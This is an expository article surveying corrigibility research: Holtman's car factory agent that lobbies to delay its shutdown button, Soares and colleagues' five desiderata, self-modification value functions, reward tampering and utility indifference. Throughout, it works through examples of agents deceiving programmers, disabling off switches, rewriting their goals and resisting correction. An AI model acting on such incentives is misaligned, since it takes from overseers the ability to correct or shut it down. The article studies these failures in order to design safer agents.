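# Recursive self-referential utility functions and corrigibility

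## Value functions, self-reference and the tests of corrigibility

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people shut it down or change its goals. AI safety researchers study corrigibility mostly in mathematical models, where an agent is a program that picks the actions that score highest on a formula its designers wrote. In some proposed designs, this formula includes the agent's own expectations or future decisions, which makes it a self-referential utility function. In theory, such a function can make an agent indifferent to its own off switch. It also causes mathematical problems, because the score and the agent's behaviour depend on each other.

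### A factory with a button

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nothing. At first, a petrol car scores 2 and an electric car scores 1. The people around the factory gradually discover the drawbacks of petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that changes the agent's goal. From then on, a petrol car scores −2, while an electric car still scores 1.

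The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend its remaining capacity on lobbying, either to delay the button press or to bring it forward. The agent's lobbying power is the number of steps by which one act of lobbying moves the press. Holtman suggests reading the button as a new law against petrol cars and the scores as profit margins.

Pressing this button replaces the factory's goal with another, and the factory shuts down only if the new goal is to stop. Even in the general case, the literature uses the term "normal reward", R_N, for the scoring rule before the press and "shutdown reward", R_S, for the rule after it.

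### Reward, policy and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of how programs learn from rewards, defines the standard terms. A reward function scores each step, for instance 20 for ten petrol cars made before the button is pressed. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The discount factor, γ, reduces a reward for each step of delay. The factory simulations use 0.9, so a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The utility of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards. The value of a situation, V, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy.

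Finding V does not require adding up every possible future from scratch. For the best policy it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, R(s, a) is the reward for action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum runs over every possible s′. So the value now is the highest achievable total of immediate reward and discounted value one step later.

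Take the factory at step 6, with a lobbying power of 0.1. One act of lobbying delays the press by only a tenth of a step, but a press can come only at the end of a step, so it slips to the end of step 7. From step 8 onward the futures are identical and the sum can leave them out. At step 7 the agent can earn at most 20 if nobody has pressed the button (ten petrol cars) and 10 if somebody has (ten electric ones). That makes the main options at step 6 worth:

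- ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29
- nine petrol cars and lobbying for delay: 18 + 0.9 × 20 = 36
- ten electric cars: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

The maximum is 36, so the agent lobbies. Giving up one car now buys a whole extra step of petrol production.

Working backward like this requires a last step. For runs without one, the value iteration algorithm starts with any guess at V, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the equation, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats. Murphy explains that when γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, 22 rounds reduce that error to less than a tenth of its original size.

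### Two places where the agent enters its own formula

The value function V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so in a loose sense every planning agent refers to itself. This is harmless as long as the agent can assume that its future self will maximise the same reward function R as it does today. If the agent or someone else can rewrite its code, that assumption fails, and the agent's forecast has to include future selves with different goals.

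Holtman handles this by placing the reward function inside the modelled world, next to the cars and the button, where events can overwrite it. Value then involves two reward functions, a function c that keeps the score and a function r that drives the actions:

V(c; r, x) = expected value of [ c's score for this step + γ · V(c; r′, x′) ]

Here x stands for the rest of the world, and r′ and x′ for what the world contains one step later. An agent that maximises r chooses the action using its own value function, V(r; ...). The forecast is therefore self-referential, because the value depends on future actions, which themselves depend on value.

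Suppose that before the press, the factory agent could install a new goal under which an electric car scores 3. Its successor would switch to electric cars, which earn 10 a step under the old goal, whereas petrol cars would have earned 20. The present agent foresees this loss and keeps its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model in which every action also selects the policy for the next step. The paper calls an agent realistic if it foresees such changes and judges the results by its present utility function.

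A reward function can also refer to the agent's own value function, V. Holtman's reward function includes a term, f, that applies once, right after the button press. In the basic factory example, f is zero. A correction function instead sets f to an amount computed from V, so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the press. This makes the definition recursive, because V is a sum of rewards that includes f, and f depends on V.

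The two kinds of self-reference differ in what it takes to score a finished run. If the self-reference is only in the forecast, someone who knows nothing about the agent can compute the score by counting the cars made before and after the press. If the reward contains a value term, the score depends on what the agent would have earned in steps that never happened, so someone must first solve the agent's planning problem. A design can contain both kinds of self-reference, as Holtman's corrected agent does.

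### Why an agent would protect its goal

These definitions don't make an agent attached to its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that planning does, for almost every sufficiently advanced system and almost any goal. The agent compares futures using its present utility function. If that function changed, its later self would work for something else, and the later self's actions would usually score worse by the present function than those of an unchanged self. The agent therefore judges a change of goal to be a bad outcome and has reason to use some resources to prevent it.

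Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent to which a malicious arsonist gives the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its original purpose. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. An unplugged chess robot plays no more chess, so the robot gives a very low rating to any action that lets someone unplug it. This requires only a preference for more games of chess, not a fear of death. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

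Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if storing it took up too much memory. It might add a desire for revenge and show it to rivals as a deterrent. The third exception is self-referential. An agent whose utility is the total time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero does best by overwriting that function. Omohundro thought this case was obscure and that probably no one would want to build such a system. The case involves the agent's stored code, not its value function, but it shows that a utility function that mentions the agent can reverse the usual incentive to preserve that function.

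Everitt and colleagues showed that the argument for goal preservation holds only for agents that are realistic in their sense. Other ways of computing value make an agent indifferent to self-modification, or even make it prefer to modify itself. Realism has mixed effects on safety, because a realistic agent will preserve a good goal but will also resist its designers' attempts to fix a wrong one.

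### The five desiderata

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a small formal problem. The programmers have a first attempt at a goal, which may be flawed, and a second utility function that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The combination has to meet at least five conditions:

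1. If someone presses the button, shutting down is the agent's best option.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. When the agent builds helpers or successors, it has an incentive to build only ones that also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal goal.

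The last condition rules out trivial solutions, such as an agent that never does anything. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions.

Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together, and two theorems in the paper show why. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if nobody presses, and the probability of a press is one half. Deceiving the programmers would lower that probability to one tenth, but leave the agent with 9 points instead of 10 if nobody presses. If shutdown is worth nothing, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Deception remains better until shutdown is worth 7.75 points. Suppose another trick also reduces the 10 points to 9, but raises the probability of a press to nine tenths. The agent does better with this trick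 than with honesty once shutdown is worth more than 10.25 points.

Between those two figures, the agent has no reason to attempt either manipulation, but only because both carry a utility penalty. The smaller the penalty, the narrower the safe range, and with no penalty only compensation of exactly 10 is safe. Overcompensating is no safer than undercompensating. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

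One could instead penalize the agent for lying, lobbying or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues consider this generally unsatisfactory. A penalty does not remove the agent's motive, so the agent has a reason to search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. Omohundro had made much the same point about barriers to self-modification, which a capable agent would treat as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a proxy to do what it cannot do itself.

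### What the uncorrected agent does

The factory agent passes the first test. In every simulated run that includes a press before the final step, it switches to electric cars at once. It fails the second. Holtman ran it at a range of lobbying powers, a parameter that partly stands for the loopholes left in whatever rules are supposed to stop lobbying. At any power above zero, the agent lobbied for delay:

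| Lobbying power (steps per act) | Acts of lobbying | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | end of step 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | end of step 7 |
| 0.3 | 4 | end of step 8 |
| 0.6 | 12 | end of step 14 |
| 0.7 | 19 | end of step 20 |
| 1.0 | 19 | end of step 25, the last |
| 2.0 | 10 | never |
| 5.0 | 4 | never |

When the lobbying power L is below 1, each act of lobbying delays the button press by less than one step, so the button is eventually pressed even if the agent lobbies all the time. Non-stop lobbying delays the press until about step 6/(1 − L). At L = 0.7 that is step 20, and the agent lobbies in each of the first 19 steps. At L = 0.6 the limit is step 15, but the agent delays the press only until step 14. The last step of delay would take two more acts of lobbying, one of them at the very start, where the loss of utility is not discounted. Together they would reduce the agent's utility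 by slightly more than the extra petrol cars would add.

With a lobbying power above 1, the agent can prevent the button press for the whole run, and the stronger it gets, the less it lobbies. At a power of 5, it builds petrol cars for five steps, lobbies once just before the press is due, and then lobbies again every fifth step. It lobbies four times in total, giving up four cars out of a possible 250, and the button stays unpressed for the life of the factory. The amount of visible lobbying is therefore a poor guide to how much control the people have lost.

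Holtman's agent searches all possible futures with a perfect model of its world and does no learning, so its lobbying follows from the scores rather than from a quirk of training or bad luck in exploration. We cannot use the simulation to estimate how often real systems would behave this way, because they have neither perfect foresight nor a lobbying power that anyone can measure directly.

Changing the scores can remove the incentive to lobby. With lobbying power fixed at 0.6, Holtman varied the value of an electric car after the button press. At 1.5, the agent still lobbies for delay, though less than before. At 2, it stops, because the factory earns 20 points a step both before and after the press. At 2.5 and above, it lobbies for an earlier press. This matches the two theorems, in which the safe reward lies between too little and too much.

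Somebody has to find the balancing number before the agent starts, because if people wait to choose it until the button is pressed, the agent can lobby them about that choice too. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, with a way to avoid this problem by programming the agent to calculate the balancing number itself when someone presses the button.

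## Choosing which goal and which policy the agent uses to judge its future

To calculate the balancing number, the factory agent has to estimate the value of its future. Because its goal can change, the designer must first decide which goal the agent uses to score later steps and which policy it expects to follow in them. These decisions largely determine whether an agent will rewrite its own goal and whether it will resist people who try to rewrite that goal.

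### Three recursive value functions

The 2016 paper on self-modification by Everitt and colleagues compares three ways an agent could judge its future. In the paper's model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that makes no change selects its present one again. The agent can install any utility function at any step without penalty. Real systems have fewer ways to change themselves, so a proof that this agent does not harm itself should also apply to them.

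Let u be the present utility function, which gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and π the present policy. The action may install a different utility function u⁺, and with it a different policy π⁺, because the agent's next self will do whatever scores best by the new function. With h for the history so far and h′ for the history one step later, the three value functions are:

- hedonistic: V(π, h) = E[ u⁺(h′) + γ · V(π, h′) ]
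- ignorant: V(π, h) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′) ]
- realistic: V(π, h) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(π⁺, h′) ]

E[ … ] is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. At each step of the hedonistic recursion, the score comes from whichever function the agent has just installed. The other two recursions use the same u at every step.

The equations differ in only two places: the function that scores the step, and the policy inside the V on the right-hand side.

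| Value function | Goal that scores future steps | Policy in the forecast | Effect on self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present | encourages it | the agent cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | present | present | indifferent | the agent damages itself |
| Realistic | present | future | discourages it | the agent resists correction |

The name "ignorant" describes the formula, not what the agent knows. An agent whose model of the world includes its own source code can still maximise the ignorant value function. Holtman's equation with two reward functions defines a realistic value function.

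### A chess player that can edit its own goal

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a highly capable agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

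If playing chess earns 0.5 a step and γ is 0.9, keeping the goal and playing on is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose an agent that switches to the constant utility function stops playing chess. By the old utility function, it earns 0.5 for the move it makes along with the rewrite and nothing after that.

| Value function | Keep the goal | Rewrite it to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
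| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores the rewritten future with the new utility function, which gives 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent uses the old function and predicts that it will keep playing chess as before, so it expects the rewrite to make no difference. The realistic agent also uses the old function but predicts that its successor will be idle, so it counts 0.5 for the present move and nothing after that.

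Theorem 14 extends the hedonistic result to every environment. No policy does better than one that installs the constant utility function 1 at every step. A step can't score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the rewriting policy reaches that maximum whatever else it does. The same holds for a variant of the hedonistic agent that correctly forecasts its successor's behaviour, because the maximum doesn't depend on who acts.

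After the rewrite, chess no longer matters to the agent. The worst outcome Everitt and colleagues describe is a survival agent, which acts only to keep receiving its effortless score and could be hard to stop. A milder one is an agent that doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. Their warning applies particularly to reinforcement learning, where the agent usually maximises whatever reward its current reward function gives at each step.

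Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns equal ignorant values to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one particular step. The choice of successor does not affect the value because the formula takes all later actions from π, and neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs depend on the record of past modifications.

This indifference leaves the agent unprotected, because a maximiser may take either of two tied options, and here one of them can be a successor that plays terribly. A robot built this way might damage its own circuits for no reason, because its formula assigns no penalty to doing so.

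### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. If the agent's first policy is the best one according to the realistic value function (the paper proves that a best one exists), then every policy the agent later installs acts just as well as the first, judged by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy at some step also acts optimally, and that it could install a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, that bad choice makes the successor's expected value lower than that of reinstalling the original policy. An optimal policy therefore doesn't install that successor, so the next policy also acts optimally.

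The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. The agent may still install a successor that would play absurdly in a position that never comes up, or one that makes the same moves in less time.

The theorem requires that the utility function and the beliefs not depend on the record of modifications. The designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification, and Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because some modifications are useful. Their example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (*Gödel Machines*, 2003), a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a routine that searches for proofs. The routine tests candidate rewrites, each paired with a possible proof, and the machine carries one out only after the routine proves that doing so immediately gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.

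Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for something better, so a rewrite passes the test only if making it now is better than waiting for the alternatives that the search might find later. A blanket penalty on self-modification would block all such rewrites, and a utility function that allowed only beneficial ones would be hard to write. Schmidhuber points out that the proof requirement forces the machine to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that, by Gödel's incompleteness results, such improvements can exist even if the machine has unlimited computing power.

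*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) contains a weaker version of Theorem 16. There, a policy returns an action together with the policy for the next step, and the agent π* always picks the pair with the highest value. By Proposition 4, π* always picks itself again. If another policy were strictly better after some history, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. After that observation, it would pick a better pair than π* does, which is impossible because π* picks the best pair by definition.

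The argument depends on how the agent handles ties. Hibbard stipulated that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, reasoning that a change without any gain isn't worth the effort. The proposition therefore shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but it doesn't cover other policies with the same value. Theorem 16 drops the stipulation and shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties.

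Everitt and colleagues add that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant chess player compares 5 with 5 and keeps its goal only because the tie-breaking rule requires a strict improvement before changing it. If the rule favored change in a tie, the player would change its goal and harm itself. A realistic player compares 5 with 0.5, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

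### What the guarantee leaves out

The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, and Theorem 16 protects only the function that reads this reward. A realistic agent could leave its utility function untouched and alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule this out.

Goal preservation can also interfere with learning. Some designs start the agent with a rough utility function and improve it as the agent learns what people want. If this improvement replaces the initial function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Designers also often make an agent explore by trying actions that look inferior, so that it can discover mistakes in its picture of the world. The agent may remove this exploration because it estimates that these trials lower its expected utility.

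Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar conflict in an agent whose definition includes regular updates to the human values it serves. The agent chooses its actions using a version of those values that it treats as fixed, even though its definition requires replacing that version with newer ones. This mismatch may lead the agent to remove the updates.

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent maximises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents whose initial policy may fall short of the best discounted value by up to ε. For these agents, the guarantee can weaken exponentially over time. A loss of δ at step t reduces the initial discounted value by only γ^(t−1) · δ, so an initial error of ε allows an expected loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, capped at the maximum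 value the agent could obtain.

In the chess example, if ε is 0.1 (2% of the value of 5), then by step 39 the bound no longer rules out a successor that earns nothing. This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes within a factor of γ of the bound, so no general proof could give a much stronger guarantee. Heavier discounting weakens the bound faster, because the agent gives less weight to the distant damage it permits.

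Errors in what the agent knows behave differently. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 a step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 by the correct measure, and this limit doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues found the same for limited errors in the agent's beliefs and for a discount factor that is too low. Setting ε to zero in their argument gives a much shorter proof of Theorem 16.

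### When other people change the goal

So far the agent has been the one doing the rewriting. Now suppose that the chess agent's operators want to give it a different goal, and that after the change it would earn only 0.1 a step by the old measure. It can block the change, but doing so costs one step's earnings. The realistic agent compares:

- accepting: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4
- resisting: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5

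It resists, for the same reason that it refused to rewrite its own goal.

Under these assumptions, the realistic agent accepts a correction that takes away no more than a fraction (1 − γ)/γ of its old earnings per step. With γ at 0.9, that is about 11%, so it would accept a new goal that still earned 0.45 a step by the old measure. With γ at 0.99, the fraction falls to about 1%. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future therefore accepts less correction, because the one step's earnings it loses by resisting are small compared with the future earnings it protects.

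A hedonistic agent would judge the operators' proposal by how easy the new goal is to satisfy. It would welcome a goal that yielded more than about 0.45 per step on that goal's own scale and resist a harder one, regardless of what either goal meant for chess. It is therefore no more corrigible than the realistic agent, since operators sometimes need to replace an easy goal with a harder one.

An agent with the ignorant value function plans as if its goal will never change, using its present goal and present policy for the whole forecast. Accepting is worth 5 to this agent, because it expects to keep playing chess under its present goal. Resisting is still worth 4.5, so it accepts.

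The car factory gives the same result. At step 6 the original agent preferred lobbying, by 36 to 29. An agent that ignores the coming button press expects petrol cars to score 2 at step 7 whatever it does, so it expects 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 without lobbying and 18 + 0.9 × 20 = 36 with it. It builds ten petrol cars, somebody presses the button, and at step 7 it switches to electric cars. More lobbying power would not change this, because the agent always expects lobbying to leave it with one fewer car and no benefit.

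### Agents that consider or ignore changes of goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of planning. Both kinds of agent score the future by their current reward function. One, which is the realistic agent under a new name, considers how later changes to that function will affect its actions, and the other ignores this.

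Their test case is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user standing on the grid, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two squares where the agent itself can change the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues worked out the best behaviour for three agents:

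- A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, uses the special squares to make both objects valuable and then collects both.
- A considering agent keeps away from the user and from the special squares, and collects rocks.
- An ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the special squares. The user corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds.

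The considering agent has the harder planning problem. It starts at the last step and works backward. For every situation and every reward function it might have by then, it works out what its future self would do, and it uses the answers to choose its earlier actions. The ignoring agent scores whole policies by its present reward function, picks the best one and carries out only that policy's first action. At the next step it plans again with whatever reward function it then has, so it pursues a new goal as soon as it gets one, even though it had not planned for the change.

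The claim that an ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function rests on two assumptions. The first is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The second is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have later.

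Concluding that a considering agent's only interest is in preserving its reward function requires a third assumption, that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. An ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold only partly in many settings, so designers have to judge case by case how much the exceptions matter.

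### What ignoring the change costs

An agent that doesn't resist changes to its goal also doesn't guard against bad ones. The ignoring agent treats a correction by its operators, a software fault and an attack alike, because none of them appears in its forecast. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

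The agent's acceptance of correction is also shallow. In the chess example, resisting lost by half a point only because the agent earned nothing during the step it spent resisting. If resisting didn't forfeit those earnings, the two options would tie at 5. And if a move that happened to cut off the operators' access earned 0.51 instead of 0.5, the agent would make that move for the extra hundredth of a point, without aiming to escape correction.

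Experiments with learning agents show a similar trade-off for disturbances to an agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when something overrides the action that a policy selects. One of the algorithms they tested was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each situation s. After every step it moves the estimate toward

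R + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum values the next situation s′ as if the agent will be free to take its best action there, even if a supervisor is about to stop it. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore arrives at the values that would be correct if nobody ever interfered, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

Four algorithms were trained on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the goal.

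| Algorithm | How it estimates the future | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | assumes the best next action | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | assumes the next action that its policy selects | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | uses the next action that actually happens | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | compares whole policies by total reward | yes | no |

None of the four algorithms behaved well in both worlds. An algorithm that takes account of overridden actions treats the supervisor as another obstacle. An algorithm that ignores them leaves the switch alone, but it also fails to account for the whisky's effects. These experiments changed the agents' actions, not their goals, so they support the comparison only by analogy. Everitt and colleagues do draw the connection, suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes of goal and that some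 forms of Sarsa may naturally consider them.

A designer can sometimes escape the trade-off by deciding for each kind of disturbance whether the agent should ignore it. For the whisky, the training program could record the action that the policy selected and treat the stumbling as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt expect that Q-learning would then avoid the whisky, and it could still ignore the off switch. The method works only if the disturbance depends only on what the policy would do in the present situation. The designer must also know in advance which disturbances are accidents and which are legitimate interventions.

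Separating the two kinds of disturbance doesn't help the agent plan ahead for legitimate changes. An ignoring agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after the correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. In the car factory, it might sign a contract at step 6 for enough petrol engines to last until step 25, even if it had every reason to expect the button press at the end of step 6. It would judge the contract a good deal because its plan contains no step at which it stops building petrol cars.

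## Adding the agent's own expected value to its reward so that shutdown costs it nothing

An ignoring agent plans as if its goal will never change, so it accepts a new goal from an attacker as readily as any other. A correction function can be more selective. The agent forecasts the shutdown button press like any other event, and its reward function adds exactly the expected value it would lose from the press. The function doesn't compensate for other goal changes, so the agent still has a reason to guard against them. Researchers call this approach utility indifference because the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button.

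### Why a payment fixed in advance fails

A designer could try to write the compensation into the reward function before the factory opens, but the amount would have to be exact. Of the scores for an electric car tested in Holtman's simulations, only 2 stopped the lobbying.

A lump sum can also give the agent a reason to delay the button press. If the press comes at the end of step 6, the agent loses 10 points in each of the 19 remaining steps, a discounted total of 86.5, which a lump sum of 86.5 exactly offsets. But if the agent can delay the press until just before the last step, it loses only 10 points and still receives 86.5.

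Circumstances also change while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose than its programmers allowed for, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent whose prospects collapse could escape the loss by getting someone to press the shutdown button.

### Letting the agent calculate the payment

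The proposal that the agent work out the amount itself goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). In its opening scenario, a person with a finger on a detonator watches a powerful AI. An AI that means to defect would normally take control of the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to take that step, and the person could still stop it. The designers could set the two utilities equal by hand only if they knew the utility of a successful defection, and in that case they would do better to set that utility to zero.

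Armstrong's correction works without this knowledge. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Call the ones with result 1 E₁ and the ones with result 0 E₀, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the expected utility of each group. For every world ω in E₁, the new utility function is

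v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and everywhere else it equals the old function u. If the AI expects 2 from the worlds with an explosion and 10 from those without, every world in E₁ gains 8 and both groups are worth 10. The ranking of worlds within each group stays the same. Armstrong proved that, before X happens, the AI's decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. The designers can therefore make it almost certain.

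Five years later, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied the idea to off switches and changes of goal. Pressing a button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event on the wire lets the signal through almost every time. The designers make the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through, a correction that changes only what the agent values. They could instead make the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, but that condition is hard to define in basic terms, and giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects.

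Suppose an authorised signal tells the agent to switch from a utility function u to another, v. Until then, the agent has been maximising u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier switches. When the signal arrives, it begins to maximise

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

Here u→v means that the signal got through, and u→u means that it failed and left the agent with u permanently. The agent subtracts what it expects to achieve by its new standard and adds what it would have achieved by its old one. In the 25-step factory, a press at the end of step 6 would subtract 86.5 for electric cars and add 173 for petrol cars, a net addition of 86.5 to the agent's reward. If the agent delayed the press until just before the last step, the net addition would be only 10.

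Armstrong proved that such an agent purely maximises u before the switch and v afterward, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. The proof requires the agent's achievable utility to be bounded. The result also implies that the agent makes no preparations for the switch. If the agent can raise u by 3 now, or by 5 at a date after the switch, it waits. By then it no longer cares about u, so it never acts to raise it.

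### A correction for the three-step model

Soares and colleagues built the correction into their model with one action before the possible button press and one after it. Let a₁ be the first action, U_N the normal utility function and U_S the one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

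The first expectation is the normal utility the agent would get, after taking action a₁, if nobody pressed the button. The second is the shutdown utility it would get if somebody did.

The designer can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. The expectations depend on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses by its full utility function, and that function contains f. But a₁ is already in the past when the agent chooses its second action, so f(a₁) is a fixed number, and adding it to every option doesn't change which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the action that is best by U_S alone, and the designer can work out f from that.

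In the earlier example, an honest agent expected 10 points if nobody pressed the button, and deceiving the programmers reduced this to 9 while making a press less likely. With the correction, honesty is worth 10 and deception 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent loses a point by deceiving, however much the deception changes the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the agent won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

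The condition "no press" still leaves a loophole, which Soares and colleagues found in their own design: the agent can gain by arranging for bad luck to trigger the button. A reader's comment on Armstrong's later blog post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, raised a similar worry about his version. In the comment's example, an agent builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and turns each unit into a paperclip, for an average of 5.5 paperclips. If the agent instead builds a helper that presses the button whenever it receives five units or fewer, the average across cases with no press is 8, and a correction based on "no press" credits the agent with 8 in every case.

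Armstrong replied that the intended comparison is with a press whose signal fails. After a failed press, the average is 3, so the agent expects half of 8 plus half of 3, which is again 5.5, and the trick gains nothing. The random event on the wire therefore also makes the agent compare cases that differ only in whether the signal arrives.

### Holtman's correction function

A factory agent acts many times, and the press may come after any step. Holtman's full reward function, R, therefore has three cases:

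- While nobody has pressed the button, R = R'_N.
- In the step right after the press, R = R_S + f.
- In every later step, R = R_S.

R'_N is the normal reward R_N plus an optional safety term g, which is zero throughout this section. R_S is the shutdown reward, which here penalises petrol cars. In the corrected agent, f is

f_c = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

Here x is the state of the world just after the button press, including the machines, the cars and the button, but excluding the agent's own reward function. As before, the reward function before the comma in V measures the reward, and the one next to x determines the agent's actions. V(R'_N, R'_N x) is therefore the total discounted normal reward that an agent with the normal goal would earn from this state onward. V(R_S, R_S x) is the total discounted shutdown reward that an agent with the shutdown goal would earn from the same state.

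The first term compensates the agent for the normal reward it loses, and the second cancels the reward it expects under the new goal. Neither term contains the compensatory reward f_c, so the agent can calculate both without knowing f_c in advance.

The proof that the added reward works assumes that the agent always acts to keep its stored reward function unchanged, before and after the press. R already contains all three cases, so the press changes only which case applies. The proof also assumes that the scores and the rest of the world don't depend on which of the three reward functions, R, R'_N or R_S, the agent has stored. V_N(x) denotes the first term of f_c, and V_S(x) denotes the second.

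After the agent receives the compensating reward, R equals R_S for the rest of the run, so the agent acts exactly like one with the shutdown goal, and its value in a situation y is V_S(y).

Now go back one step, to the moment right after the press. An action is worth

E[ R_S + f_c(x) + γ · V_S(y) ]

where y is the situation one step later. The payment f_c(x) depends only on the situation the agent is already in, so it raises every option by the same amount. The agent picks the action that an agent with the shutdown goal would pick. Without the payment, the Bellman equation gives that action a value of V_S(x). With the payment, the total is

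V_S(x) + V_N(x) − V_S(x) = V_N(x)

The press therefore leaves the agent with exactly the value it would have had with its normal goal.

Before the press, the agent evaluates each possible future by adding up the normal rewards until the press, then adding V_N(x) for everything after it. An agent with only the normal goal would use the same number there, so the two calculations match term by term. If both agents break ties the same way, they take the same actions, and the corrected agent follows R'_N until somebody presses the button.

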